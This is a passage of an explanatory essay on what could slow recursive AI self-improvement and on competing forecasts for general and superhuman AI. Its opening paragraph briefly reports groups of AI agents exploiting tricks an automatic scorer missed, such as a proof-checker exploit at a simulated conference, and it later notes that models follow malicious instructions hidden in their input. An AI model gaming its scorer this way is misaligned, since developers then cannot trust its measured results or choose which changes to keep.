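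This evaluation problem may be the most serious obstacle to recursive self-improvement, because a lab that can't tell whether a new model is better can't choose which changes to keep. Tests quickly stop being useful, as ARC-AGI-3 did within eight months. Groups of agents with plenty of computation also find tricks that an automatic scorer wasn't built to notice, such as the one with the proof checker at the simulated conference. AI can help by writing new tests, setting problems for other AIs and watching for cheating. Developers could also judge systems by open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, which are harder to exhaust but give feedback slowly. Genewein and colleagues consider measuring general ability beyond the human level an unsolved problem.

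Money, energy and chips could run short as well. Even if a company has enough chips, many may sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from other chips. But better AI could also earn more money to pay for expansion. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's increasing share of the total. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so combined growth would have sped up even if neither company's growth rate had changed.

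The current approach to training may also prove inadequate. Models still invent facts, follow malicious instructions hidden in their input and do not learn continually. Developers have reduced some of these faults by adding to the approach, and even AI below human level could help them look for a new one.

Research tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training 18 times as many people takes decades. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a lab could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after about 15 months. But those researchers would also need chips for their experiments, which would leave fewer chips to run the researchers themselves.

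Physical experiments can also delay the loop, since a factory has to make each new chip design. If today's models can't form new concepts from raw observations (the abstraction barrier), they may need even more contact with the world, and improvement could slow to the pace of ordinary science. But a better researcher chooses experiments well and needs fewer of them. A large group of AIs might also become superhuman by combining existing concepts, even if none of them could invent a new one. Physical delays constrain drug development more than AI software, so the loop could run for some time before it had to wait for a factory.

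Governments or companies could also slow AI down deliberately. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was measuring his own company's acceleration at the time. In a statement reproduced by Clark, leaders of AI companies said that society may need the option to gain time, but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A serious accident could change this by making voters and regulators willing to accept the drawbacks of slowing down. However, rules in only one country might move the research elsewhere.

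### Forecasts with different milestones

In mid-2024 an AI researcher predicted general intelligence within three to five years, and leaned towards three. He meant an agent that could plan, act, compare the result with what it expected and adjust, and do this coherently over long periods, even if it didn't achieve every goal. He thought the world models of the time were good enough, and allowed two or three years for deliberate reasoning, one or two for acting in the physical world, and another one or two to combine everything.

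Progress on the list has been uneven. Reasoning came much sooner than he expected, when OpenAI released o1 a few months after his forecast. Physical action has taken longer, and at the end of 2025 SIMA 2 still acted only in virtual worlds. He also expected agents to improve their world models through experience, which remains an open problem. His deadline falls between 2027 and 2029, so the forecast could still come true.

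The history of this list supports Goel's argument that AI progress isn't a smooth exponential. Each new capability brings a burst of improvement, but the size of the burst is little help in predicting when researchers will discover how to teach the next capability.

Mowshowitz quotes a much narrower forecast by Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. This milestone concerns one kind of work at one company, so AI could reach it while still being bad at other work, such as running a hospital.

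The Forecasting Research Institute set a far broader milestone in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's findings and most of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so its members might give earlier dates now.

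Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reports that 91% of the company's staff who responded to its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve. The staff see unreleased models, which should improve their forecasts, but people who join an AI company probably expect more from AI to begin with.

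The staff and the panel could both be right, because a Nobel-level discovery takes one outstanding result in one field, while the panel's milestone depends on the slowest occupation. Superintelligence is a different milestone from both, since it would have to outperform large groups of experts, so a forecast for either doesn't directly give a date for superintelligence.

### Would gains arrive together or field by field?

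Suppose that by some date AI has a 95% chance of matching the best professionals in each of 100 occupations. If one shared ability determines success in all of them, the chance that AI has matched every occupation is also 95%. If each occupation depends on a separate set of skills, the chance is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. People who agree about each occupation can therefore disagree by decades about when AI will match all of them, depending on how much they expect skill in one occupation to transfer to others.

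If skills transfer broadly, better reasoning or planning would improve performance in many fields at once, including fields nobody had built training for. If models instead learn separate narrow skills, developers would have to prepare training for each field. They would start where customers pay well and software can check the answers, so programming and mathematics would come early and management late.

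So far the order of progress looks more like the second pattern. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* says reasoning models have made their most striking gains in fields where answers are easy to verify. The transfer experiments suggest a mixture of the two patterns. Practice in programming helped a great deal with hacking, but practice in other subjects did little for logic puzzles.

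Even if skills stay narrow, the gaps in AI's ability between fields could shrink. AI research consists largely of code and measurable results, so AI may automate much of it early. Automated researchers could then build practice environments for law, accounting and architecture far faster than people can. Fields where a single attempt takes years, such as drug development or running a large company, would still lag, and a system that had not mastered them would fall short of superintelligence.
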